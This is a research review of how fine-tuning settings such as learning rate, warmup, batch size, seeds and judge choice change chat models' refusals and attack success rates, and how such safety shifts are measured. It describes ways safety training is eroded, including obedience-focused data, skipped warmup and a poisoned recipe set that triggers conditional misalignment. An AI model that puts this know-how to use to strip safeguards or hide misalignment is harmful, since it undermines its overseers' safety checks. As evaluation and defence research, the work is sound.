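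After many passes, a model may lower its training loss by memorizing individual answers without getting better at new examples. If the slower run memorizes more, the faster one will have learned more of the general task at the same training loss, and that might still explain why it forgets more. Rofin and colleagues matched on training loss because they wanted to compare models that had met the training objective equally well. A researcher who wants to rule out differences in learning should also match the loss on held-out examples or the score on the new task. Prashant and colleagues compared runs with nearly equal task scores and still found large differences in forgetting, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

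*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports the opposite effect in one case, where the lower learning rate did more damage. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on worked reasoning problems and tested it on AIME24, a mathematics competition, and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Model | AIME24 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 14.7% | 64.2% |
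| Rate 0.00005, one pass | 44.3% | 54.3% |
| Rate 0.00001, one pass | 28.7% | 40.5% |
| Rate 0.00001, two passes | 39.0% | 41.6% |

After one pass, the low-rate model had learned less mathematics than the high-rate model and lost more of its ability to follow instructions. A second pass brought its mathematics score much closer to the high-rate model's but hardly improved its instruction following. These runs were not matched on loss. Instruction following may get worse early in this kind of training and recover later, and the low-rate run might not have reached the recovery yet. Tracking both runs until their losses were equal would test this.

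### How low the learning rate should go

Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate for fine-tuning that doesn't hurt performance on the new task. Marek and colleagues pre-trained models with 6 million weights on English until all had the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish at different learning rates until they again had equal losses. Lowering the fine-tuning rate reduced forgetting of English only down to a certain point, below which it just made training take longer.

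Training runs with very small steps all follow nearly the same path, so halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed without changing where the model ends up. Any forgetting that remains with such small steps can't come from large steps, so it is a better estimate of the effect of the data alone. It still depends on the optimizer and the starting model. In the same experiment, models pre-trained at higher learning rates forgot less, even though every model started fine-tuning with the same loss on English.

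Training at such low learning rates may be impractical with large models. Marek and colleagues found that replay, which mixes earlier training text into the new data, lets a model train quickly at a high rate with little forgetting. When the original text was unavailable, text generated by the model before fine-tuning worked about as well. But replay changes the data, so a researcher who adds it to only one of two runs can't attribute the difference between them to the learning rate.

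### From abilities to refusals

These studies mostly measured knowledge, reasoning and loss on ordinary text, so we need separate evidence to know whether the learning rate affects refusals in the same way.

Joshi and colleagues come closest to providing it, because their nine tests of earlier abilities include one of refusals and one of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). At high learning rates, most of the forgetting appeared in tests that require written answers, including these two, while multiple-choice scores fell less. But a model that can no longer write coherent answers can fail a refusal test without giving useful help with a harmful request. A researcher would have to read the answers to tell incoherent ones from harmful ones.

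The loss-matched comparison is easy to apply to chat models. The researcher fine-tunes a model at several learning rates, measures the attack success rate at every checkpoint and plots it against training loss and the score on the new task. Checkpoints should be most frequent in the first hundred steps, where Rofin and colleagues found that most of the difference between learning rates arises.

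## Telling a real safety shift from seed noise and judge error

Two fine-tuned models can differ in attack success rate (ASR) even when their data and recipes are the same. The ASR depends partly on the training seed, the harmful requests in the test, chance in the model's answers, and the judge, usually another language model, that labels each answer. A researcher has to show that a shift is larger than these sources of error could produce before looking for a cause in the data or the optimizer.

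### Identical runs with different seeds

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured the effect of the seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, with 14,624 examples each. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds for five passes through the data, and saved a checkpoint after every pass, which gave 100 checkpoints. A further experiment added 50. They used an automatic judge to count how many of the 440 unsafe requests in the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench each checkpoint fulfilled.

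Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the increase was real, but its size was less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four passes fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. A 9-point drop in a single run of a new recipe might therefore be due to the seed alone.

Some of that gap comes from random variation in the answers. If each of the 440 answers had an independent 77.5% chance of fulfilling the request, one model's score would have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and five such scores would typically span about 4.6 points. The observed span was twice as wide, but it was the widest of many, so it exaggerates the typical effect of a seed.

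The other 50 checkpoints came from fine-tuning Llama on its own answers to the same questions, again with five seeds. These models were much less harmful than those trained on the human-written answers. The recipe was the same, so the difference points to a data effect.

### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the fine-tuned Llama models but had no discernible effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who fine-tuned only one model might have found the opposite.

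Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models without fine-tuning them, repeating each request 20 times at various temperatures. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed between refusal, partial help and full compliance. At temperature 0, where every repeat should give the same answer, the label still changed for 5–12% of requests. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the chips' arithmetic and to inconsistent judging. Full compliance was least common at the highest temperature, possibly because the answers had become less coherent.

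In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against testing at temperature 0 to remove noise. Suppose a model's first token determines whether it refuses or complies, and fine-tuning raises the probability of complying from 10% to 40%. At temperature 0 the model refuses both before and after fine-tuning, so the test shows no change. A rise from 45% to 55% would look like a switch from never complying to always complying. Miller recommends keeping the normal temperature and averaging several answers to each question.

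### Lost capability that looks like lost safety

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets. They used four LoRA settings (two ranks, each with two choices of layers) and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They tested the checkpoints on 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections and labelled the answers with Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier.

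Two of the datasets require very short answers. ARC has multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter, and BoolQ asks for "True" or "False". Models trained on these datasets often answered the safety questions in the same way. One replied "FALSE" when asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder.

Llama Guard labelled many incoherent replies unsafe, even though such replies help nobody. The next table gives the percentage of answers it labelled unsafe before fine-tuning and at the checkpoint with the highest task accuracy.

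| Model | Before | Maths (GSM8k) | Science with reasoning | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

After training on ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen 4B had mostly lost the ability to answer in sentences, and Llama Guard misclassified this as a loss of safety. This error contributed to ARC appearing to harm the Qwen models more than anything else did.

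Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's errors largely cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change. They cancel only if the judge makes the same errors on both sets of answers. Training on ARC breaks that condition because it fills the second set with one-letter replies, which Llama Guard often misclassifies. Scoring the answers again wouldn't reveal the problem. Kaplan's judge gave 98.5% of 600 replies the same label twice, but a judge can repeat its mistakes.

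Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers in every safety test. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate how improbable each answer was as ordinary text, and harmfulness scores rose with perplexity. This check can find stray letters but may miss fluent, irrelevant replies. When Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama for insults to use at a family dinner, it produced a harmless sentence about the economy, and the judge counted the request as fulfilled.

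Someone therefore has to read a sample of the answers. The forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on ordinary, harmless datasets, after which the standard automatic evaluation showed emergent misalignment. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the evaluation had overestimated it by counting several kinds of response that did not fit the definition.

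### Refusal and harmfulness

Judges also disagree because they measure different things. The SORRY-Bench judge checks whether an answer complies with the request, and Llama Guard checks whether the answer is unsafe. A model asked how to poison somebody might explain why poisoning is dangerous without giving instructions. That answer is not a plain refusal, but it may be safe.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the two judges on models fine-tuned on Alpaca, whose answers were long enough to be mostly coherent. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness. For the smallest Llama, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes while compliance rose overall, so further training would appear to improve safety when judged by harmfulness but reduce it when judged by compliance.

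The simplest refusal test looks for fixed phrases such as "I can't help with that". *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compares such a test with Llama Guard on 91,090 answers to harmful requests, and the two disagree on 9,653 (10.6%). One reply advised the user to be respectful and kind online, which matched none of the phrases but would not have helped an attacker. Disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel in the average, but if most go the same way, they could account for a shift of several percentage points.

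The choice of requests can also change the direction of the measured shift. After training on GSM8k, Llama 8B was much less harmful than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on requests selected for clearly harmful intent. A researcher can check for these problems by running several benchmarks, scoring the same saved answers with a refusal judge and a harmfulness judge, and reading the answers on which the judges disagree.

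### The stopping point

In the same experiments, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were close to their original rates, and Qwen 4B, which had started at 27%, was safer than before. Only the smallest Llama ended with a higher average. Researchers who stopped after one or two passes would have reported that fine-tuning damaged safety, though they might have found little or no damage after five.

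Fraser and colleagues found no such recovery, as their models' harmfulness kept rising or stayed high through all five passes. But each pass involved much less training, with about 230 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. For Alpaca, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used at least 800 steps per pass and a peak rate ten times as high. Fraser and colleagues' earlier, smaller-scale experiments may therefore have stopped before any recovery began.

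The judge could also explain part of the difference. Fraser and colleagues measured compliance. In the later study, the smallest Llama's compliance also rose, even as its harmfulness fell. To separate these explanations, a researcher could score both sets of saved answers with both judges and plot the results against training loss instead of the number of passes.

### Choosing settings by task accuracy

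Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing the LoRA settings and stopping point by accuracy on held-out examples of the new task, then measuring safety. Developers usually choose a model this way, so the safety result describes a model they might release. This rule also prevents researchers from picking the stopping point that makes the safety result most striking.

Their tests of SafeLoRA show how much the rule for selecting a checkpoint matters. SafeLoRA adjusts the weight changes after LoRA training to preserve the model's safety. For Llama 8B on mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint gave 2.5% harmful answers and 49.7% accuracy, while the most accurate one gave 3.2% and 67.8%. Choosing the safest checkpoint therefore lowered harmful answers by only 0.7 points and accuracy by 18 points.

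However, high task accuracy doesn't guarantee coherent answers to other questions. The Qwen 4B checkpoint with 48.7% of its answers labelled unsafe also had the best ARC accuracy. The ARC test had only 389 questions, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points at 87% accuracy, so the best of 20 checkpoints may have scored highest partly by luck.

To attribute a shift to the recipe, a researcher should compare checkpoints with equal accuracy, as in loss matching, instead of each recipe's best checkpoint. Prompts in general instruction datasets such as Alpaca have no single correct answer to score, so the researcher has to match checkpoints on held-out loss instead.

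### How the test questions are asked

Researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into harmful training data prevents emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing consistently reduced misalignment, although simple mixing made the answers less coherent as the researchers added more data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on a set of recipes in which 10–30% were for fish dishes containing poison. These models gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions but did when the questions involved fish or the sea.

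*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2026 workshop paper, traces much of the disagreement over whether mixing in harmless data works to the length of the test prompts. Lengthening the standard benchmark's short prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment of Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, while no single property of the harmless data explained the conflicting results. Rewriting the harmless examples to produce particular internal activations still greatly reduced misalignment, so the data also mattered. A study that uses only short prompts may misjudge whether a mixture works. Researchers should test every model, including the control, on prompts of several lengths and on some that resemble the training data.

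Reasoning before an answer can also hide a shift. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would seek more resources or power than a task required. With reasoning on, its rate of acceptable answers was 1.2 percentage points below that of a model trained only on correct advice, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. The same weights scored 30.4 points lower with reasoning off.

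### The error in an 11-point difference

Suppose a researcher tests two fine-tuned models on 520 harmful prompts, and they answer 16% and 5% of them. Miller gives the standard error of a rate p measured on n independent prompts, and of the difference between two such rates:

```
SE(p) = sqrt(p * (1 - p) / n)
SE(difference) = sqrt(SE_A^2 + SE_B^2)
```

The two rates have standard errors of 1.6 and 1.0 points, so the difference of 11 points has a standard error of

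√(0.16 × 0.84/520 + 0.05 × 0.95/520) = 0.0187, or about 1.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 7.3 to 14.7 points.

This calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but both models saw the same prompts. Suppose they both answered 4% of the prompts, only the first model answered another 12%, and only the second answered another 1%. Scoring each prompt by the difference between the models gives a standard error of

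√((0.12 + 0.01 − 0.11²)/520) = 0.0151, or 1.5 points.

Pairing the answers like this makes the comparison more precise without any extra testing.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the error into two parts. One comes from the choice of prompts, because a different set of 520 prompts might have been easier or harder to refuse. The other comes from chance in the answers, because the same model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Collecting several answers per prompt reduces only the second part, while adding prompts reduces both.

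The formula does not account for judge errors. If a judge wrongly labels an extra 5% of one model's answers as harmful, a larger test makes the estimated difference between the models more precise but does not remove this error.

### Why more prompts cannot replace more training runs

The interval from 7.3 to 14.7 points is good evidence that these two finished models differ. But a claim about their datasets or recipes also has to cover the models that other seeds would have produced. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds, assumed equal for both conditions, and r the number of training runs in each. The standard error then becomes approximately

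```
SE = sqrt(2 * sigma^2 / r + prompt_error^2)
```

where the prompt error is 1.87 points for 520 prompts. (With several runs it would be slightly smaller, because some of the chance in the answers also averages out.) For σ = 3 points, the results are:

| Runs per condition | Prompts | Error from prompts | Error from seeds | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
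| 1 | 5,200 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 520 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 5,200 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With one run per condition, using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the total error. Using five runs per condition reduces it far more and requires only half as many answers. With a single run, the standard error cannot fall below 4.2 points, because every prompt tests the same two models and so the same two draws of the seed. The researcher also cannot estimate σ from one run per condition.

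*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) compared several datasets and recipes for teaching models to reason in Greek. The researchers then retrained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, and the 7.7-point range was larger than every data and recipe effect they had measured. Two runs were nearly identical and one was much worse, so the seeds may cause an occasional failure, as they did with BERT, rather than an even spread. These scores measure accuracy, and safety scores could vary more or less.

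Seeds can matter much less. When Kaplan repeated the fine-tuning on entirely harmful medical advice with a new seed, the rate of acceptable answers fell by 12.4 points, compared with 12.1 in the first run. The second run with 75% harmful advice also agreed with the first within the margin of error. Two runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but these results show why researchers have to measure seed noise in each study instead of using a figure from another.

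*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, with two seeds each. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three with only one, so the verdict on those three depended on the seed. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, lost 0.99 points on a ten-point alignment scale with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was. This doesn't prove that the seeds behaved differently, because two similar effects can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. Reporting the average and spread across runs avoids reducing each run to a yes or no.

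The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula

runs per condition ≈ 2 × (3.24 × σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the true difference and 3.24 gives a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 3 points, an 11-point difference takes about two runs per condition and a 3-point difference about 21. The formula assumes that σ is already known and ignores the error from prompts, so two runs are too few in practice. A researcher could start with five runs of the comparison recipe to estimate σ, then decide whether the expected effect is large enough to study with the compute available.

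## Warmup: ten training steps and the safety of a fine-tuned Llama 2

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SamSum's dialogue summaries, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. In an appendix, they repeated the training with ten steps of linear warmup as the only change, and the ASR rose to only 3.8%. The run had more than 600 steps, so over 98% of it used the original settings.

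They made the same comparison on three other datasets: SQL Create Context (which teaches a model to turn questions into database queries), the GSM8K math problems, and 100 openly harmful examples.

| Fine-tuning data | ASR without warmup | ASR with warmup | Task score without warmup | Task score with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 51.7% | 51.9% |
| SQL | 15.4% | 3.3% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
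| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 41.7% | 41.6% |
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | – | – |

Warmup removed 19.6 of the 21.9 points that fine-tuning on SamSum had added to the ASR, and 12.1 of the 13.9 points for SQL. The models learned both tasks equally well with and without warmup, so most of this damage was an optimizer artifact. The remaining 2.3 and 1.8 points are small enough to be due to chance on a test of 330 requests.

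Less training cannot explain the improvement. The ten warmup steps add up to 5.5 steps at the full learning rate, so warmup reduced the SamSum run's training by the equivalent of 4.5 full-rate steps, less than 1% of the total.

### The interaction between warmup and data

With SamSum and the harmful examples as the two datasets, and no warmup and warmup as the two recipes, the interaction is

89.4 − 88.9 − 3.8 + 23.4 = 20.1 percentage points

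Warmup lowered the ASR by 19.6 points on the summaries and raised it by 0.5 points on the harmful examples, a change well within the noise. Switching from summaries to harmful examples raised the ASR by 65.5 points without warmup and by 85.6 with it, so leaving out warmup made the harmless dataset look more like the harmful one.

Random variation in the test requests and answers gives the interaction a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the training seed added a standard deviation of 3 points to each of the four figures, the standard error would rise to 7.0 points, and the interaction would still be nearly three times as large. The interaction also appears when measured in odds instead of percentage points. Warmup divided the odds of a harmful answer by almost 8 after fine-tuning on SamSum and left them nearly unchanged after fine-tuning on the harmful examples.

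However, the two datasets also differed in how long the model trained on them. It went through the harmful examples 25 times, which takes about 50 steps, and through SamSum three times. Another dataset in the same experiment avoids this problem. It has 100 examples designed to make the model more obedient, and the model also went through them 25 times. Warmup cut the ASR from 79.5% to 44.8%, the largest fall of all. The effect of warmup therefore varied greatly between datasets even when the training length was the same. (There is no task score for this dataset, so the model may have become safer partly by learning less from it.)

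The damage from SamSum required both the data and the missing warmup, since training on SamSum with warmup did little harm, as did training on GSM8K without it. The harmful examples were enough to cause damage with or without warmup. This is almost unavoidable, because those examples teach the model to answer harmful requests. No training recipe could teach that task equally well and leave the refusals intact, so the test for an optimizer artifact can't be applied in the usual way.

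### A defence that needed warmup

Qi and colleagues introduced warmup to support a defence they were testing, which limits how far fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of an answer. It multiplies the gradient for each token by

```
w = 2 * sigmoid(beta * (log p_original - log p_new))
```

where p_original and p_new are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give that token. They set beta to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has multiplied a token's probability by 2.7, w is 0.24 if beta is 2 and 0.95 if beta is 0.1. At the first step the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1 everywhere and the defence does nothing. Warmup keeps the early steps small until the limit takes effect.

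The main results compare the defence with warmup against ordinary fine-tuning without warmup. On SamSum, nearly all of the improvement from 23.4% to 3.2% came from warmup. Ordinary fine-tuning with warmup gave 3.8%, while the defence without warmup gave 23.1%. On SQL, either warmup or the defence was enough alone.

The defence had a far larger effect on the harmful examples, where it lowered the ASR to 29.1% without warmup and 4.6% with warmup. Qi and colleagues conclude that the safety improvement comes mostly from the defence, which is true for the harmful examples but not for SamSum.

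### The first words of an answer

Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins. On the harmful test requests, 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains theoretically why safety training relies so much on how an answer begins. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the training gradients stay concentrated on the answer's first tokens. The model's predictions for later tokens therefore remain close to the base model's.

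The chat model also has fixed openings for harmless requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The answers in SamSum and SQL begin directly with the summary or query, so the model gives their first token a very low probability. If that probability is 0.001, the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's logit is −0.999, compared with −0.2 for a later token with a probability of 0.8.

Qi and colleagues measured the gradient for each token and found that it was much larger for the first few tokens than for the rest. They suggest that the updates that remove the model's friendly openings also disrupt its refusals, which begin in the same positions.

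The timing fits this explanation. In the tracked runs, the ASR on SamSum was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end of training. On SQL, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. About nine-tenths of the damage therefore happened in the steps that warmup covers.

It also explains the interaction. Once the model has learned to skip its usual opening, the summaries contain nothing else that pushes it towards answering harmful requests. Hundreds of further steps at the full learning rate added only 3.4 points. The harmful examples push in that direction in every batch, so smaller steps at the start can only delay the effect briefly. Without warmup, the ASR reached 87.9% after six steps.

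### Large gradients under Adam

Qi and colleagues attribute the damage to "excessively larger gradient steps", but AdamW's first step after an optimizer state reset is about the same size for large and small gradients. The large gradients matter because they dominate the batch average and so determine the step's direction.

Large early gradients also make later steps smaller. Suppose a weight's gradient is 10 for the first five steps, while the model learns the new openings, and 1 afterwards. With the settings in this experiment, the weight moves by the full learning rate in each of the first five steps, but by only 0.18 times the learning rate at step ten, because v still reflects the large gradients. Without warmup, the largest steps therefore come while the first tokens dominate the gradient, whereas warmup makes those steps the smallest.

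The unusual b1 of 0.5 may have made the damage worse. For a weight whose gradient is mostly noise, a typical step is 0.58 times the learning rate when b1 is 0.5 and 0.23 times when it is 0.9. Repeating the comparison at 0.9 would show how much of the 19.6 points depends on this choice.

The model trained with warmup also learned to begin its answers with the summary, so a model can learn new openings without damaging its refusals. The size of the training steps while it learns them seems to matter more. This fits the loss-matched comparisons by Rofin and colleagues, in which higher learning rates caused more forgetting.

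### Evidence from other experiments

Several other experiments suggest that the first tokens or the first training steps matter. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracks a direction in a model's activations associated with refusing, and finds that it drifts fastest near the start of fine-tuning.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* examines the first answer token in a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples. It converts each layer's activations into token scores to compare the model's tendency to refuse with its tendency to comply. The refusal signal still grew through the layers, but the compliance signal grew more. Replacing the last layer's activations at that position with those from before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the lost margin in favour of refusal.

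The fine-tuned models could also still refuse. Making each answer start with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Five passes through 100 examples in batches of 20 take only 25 steps, so these runs may have consisted almost entirely of the dangerous early period. Their listed training settings do not include warmup, and there was no comparison with a run that used it.

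In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, training on a model's own answers did less damage, and one such dataset made the model safer after one pass. The familiar openings of those answers may also be part of the reason, but the rest of each answer was familiar too, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the openings. A more direct test would add the model's usual opening to every SamSum answer and fine-tune without warmup. If unfamiliar openings cause the damage, the model should still refuse most of what it refused before.

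### Theories of warmup

Developers used warmup long before anyone connected it with refusals, and researchers still disagree about why it works. An older theory is that Adam has seen too few gradients at first to estimate v reliably. Kalra and Barkeshli found that warmup helps mainly by giving the sharpness of the loss, adjusted for Adam's rescaling of each weight, time to fall. This sharpness usually starts high, even when large batches make the gradients reliable. A high learning rate then makes training unstable, and the effects can persist in Adam's averages.

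Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, relate sharpness to the loss itself:

sharpness ≤ H0 + H1 × (current loss − lowest possible loss)

H0 and H1 are constants that depend on the model and data. If H0 is 1 and H1 is 4, the limit on sharpness is 9 when the loss is 2 above its minimum, and 3 when it is 0.5 above. Since the largest safe step is inversely proportional to sharpness, the learning rate could triple between those points. Alimisis and colleagues prove that gradient descent can converge faster with a learning rate that grows this way than with a fixed one. In language models with 70 to 410 million weights, estimated sharpness fell roughly linearly with the loss for much of early training.

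Although those models started from random weights and Llama 2 from trained ones, the formula could still apply, because the loss on a new dataset is usually highest at the start of fine-tuning. It would then lead to much the same schedule as the loss-adaptive one of Prashant and colleagues.

But these theories explain why warmup makes training faster or more stable, and Llama 2 learned to summarise equally well without it. If instability caused the damage, it disrupted refusals without affecting the summaries. Refusals may also follow a different pattern from the training loss. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a measure of sharpness for refusals in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Measuring both kinds of sharpness at each of the first ten steps, with and without warmup, would show whether the theories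 apply here.

### Sensitivity-aware warmup

In *A Better Start* (2026), Chen, Wen and colleagues propose a warmup that adjusts itself during fine-tuning. After each step, it compares the latest changes in learning rate and loss with the previous ones. The learning rate rises more slowly if the pattern changes abruptly and faster if it stays steady. The method also increases the loss slightly when training looks unstable and reduces it when training looks smooth.

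They tested it on six language tasks with RoBERTa and on four with Llama-3.2-1B, using five seeds. The table shows some of the RoBERTa results.

| Task | Decay only | With ordinary warmup | With sensitivity-aware warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 50.5% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| MNLI | 31.8% | 84.4% | 87.0% |
| MRPC | 84.1% | 85.9% | 87.6% |

QNLI has two possible answers and MNLI has three, so the models without warmup did no better than guessing on those tasks. These were failed runs like those in the BERT studies, whereas in the SamSum case the model without warmup learned its task and lost only its refusals.

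In a separate breakdown, most of the improvement came from adjusting the loss. This is surprising because the main tests used Adam, which largely cancels changes in the overall size of the loss. The adjustment varies from step to step, so Adam doesn't cancel it completely, but the experiments don't show why it helps so much.

According to the paper, warmup keeps the model inside a "safety basin", a region of weights where it behaves reliably, but the paper measures task accuracy, stability and training time on RoBERTa, which has no refusal behaviour. No one has tested whether the adaptive schedule would protect a chat model's refusals better than ten ordinary warmup steps.

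### Other models and repeat experiments

Fine-tuning on harmless data did little damage to the safety of the other model that Qi and colleagues tested, even without warmup. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT started with an ASR of 1.8% and ended at 2.0% after SamSum and 2.8% after SQL. It learned both tasks about as well as Llama 2 did. But it was trained at a learning rate of 0.000005, a quarter of Llama 2's, so the difference could come from the model or from the training settings. Fine-tuning Llama 2 at Gemma's rate would help separate these explanations.

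The effect of warmup also depends on the starting model's safety training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. When they fine-tuned this version on SamSum, the ASR was 2.1% without warmup and 0.6% with it. Warmup lowered the ASR by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 19.6 for the original model. This supports the explanation based on openings, since the safety of a model that can recover from a bad start depends less on its first few words.

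*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) repeated part of the comparison on the same Llama 2 model. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 87.8% without warmup and 87.3% with ten warmup steps. Warmup again helped the defence that limits changes to the first tokens, lowering its ASR from 25.2% to 6.1%. The paper's text says warmup made the attack stronger, but ASR was lower with warmup in both comparisons. The experiment didn't test warmup on harmless data, where it had earlier lowered ASR from 23.4% to 3.8%.

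That result does not appear to have been repeated on a newer model. Warmup is also not always enough. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), harmless fine-tuning still removed newly added safety training, even with warmup over the first 10% of steps.

The original comparison was also a side result, with only one warmup length and one learning rate. Qi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three rounds for SamSum without warmup, but they don't report one for ordinary fine-tuning with warmup. They counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest of five harmfulness scores, so a rise in moderately harmful answers would not change the ASR.

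A researcher could repeat the test on a current chat model by fine-tuning it on SamSum with warmups of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps, using several seeds for each. Saving a checkpoint at each of the first 50 steps would show whether warmup prevents the early rise in ASR or whether the model loses its refusals and later recovers them. The researcher should also run a lower constant learning rate without warmup. If that protects refusals equally well at the same summary score, small early steps are enough and the gradual increase is unnecessary.

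## Harmless datasets and lost refusals: training settings or content

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that chat models refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on the instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly. Later studies offer two explanations. One is that particular examples look harmless but make the model more likely to answer any request, and researchers who hold this view try to find and remove those examples. The other is that the training settings are the cause, and that the same data would do little damage with better settings. The warmup experiment on Llama 2 supports the second explanation, but it changed only one setting.

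### The case for the training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimization choices often cause the loss of refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly while varying the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation (adding up the gradients of several batches before each update). They gave the models 520 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals.

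The standard recipe used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of eight examples on each of two processors. Lowering the learning rate, enlarging the batches and accumulating more gradients all reduced the attack success rate (ASR). These changes also slow learning, so the researchers trained those runs for more passes through the data. The table compares the standard settings for Llama 2 with the best ones they found and with a method that averages weights. Utility is the score on MT-Bench, in which another model rates answers to general questions from 1 to 10.

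| Fine-tuning data | Standard: ASR | Tuned: ASR | Averaged: ASR | Standard: utility | Tuned: utility | Averaged: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.70% | 4.46 | 4.89 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% | 3.08% | 4.98 | 4.67 | 5.38 |
| Obedience examples | 45.77% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.03 | 3.03 | 4.62 |

On Dolly, better settings prevented 59 of the 83 harmful answers. Kim and colleagues do not report how much results vary between seeds, and choosing the best of many runs exaggerates the improvement somewhat. But tuning also lowered the attack success rate from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3. These drops far exceed the 9-point gap that Fraser and colleagues found between their most different seeds.

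Batch size and gradient accumulation are nearly the same setting, since accumulating four batches of 16 gives the same average gradient as one batch of 64. Raising either one reduces the number of updates. One pass through Dolly's 14,400 examples takes 900 updates with batches of 16 and 225 with batches of 64. With Adam, the weights can then move only about a quarter as far in one pass at the same learning rate. Lowering the learning rate also limits how far they move, although extra passes partly offset this.

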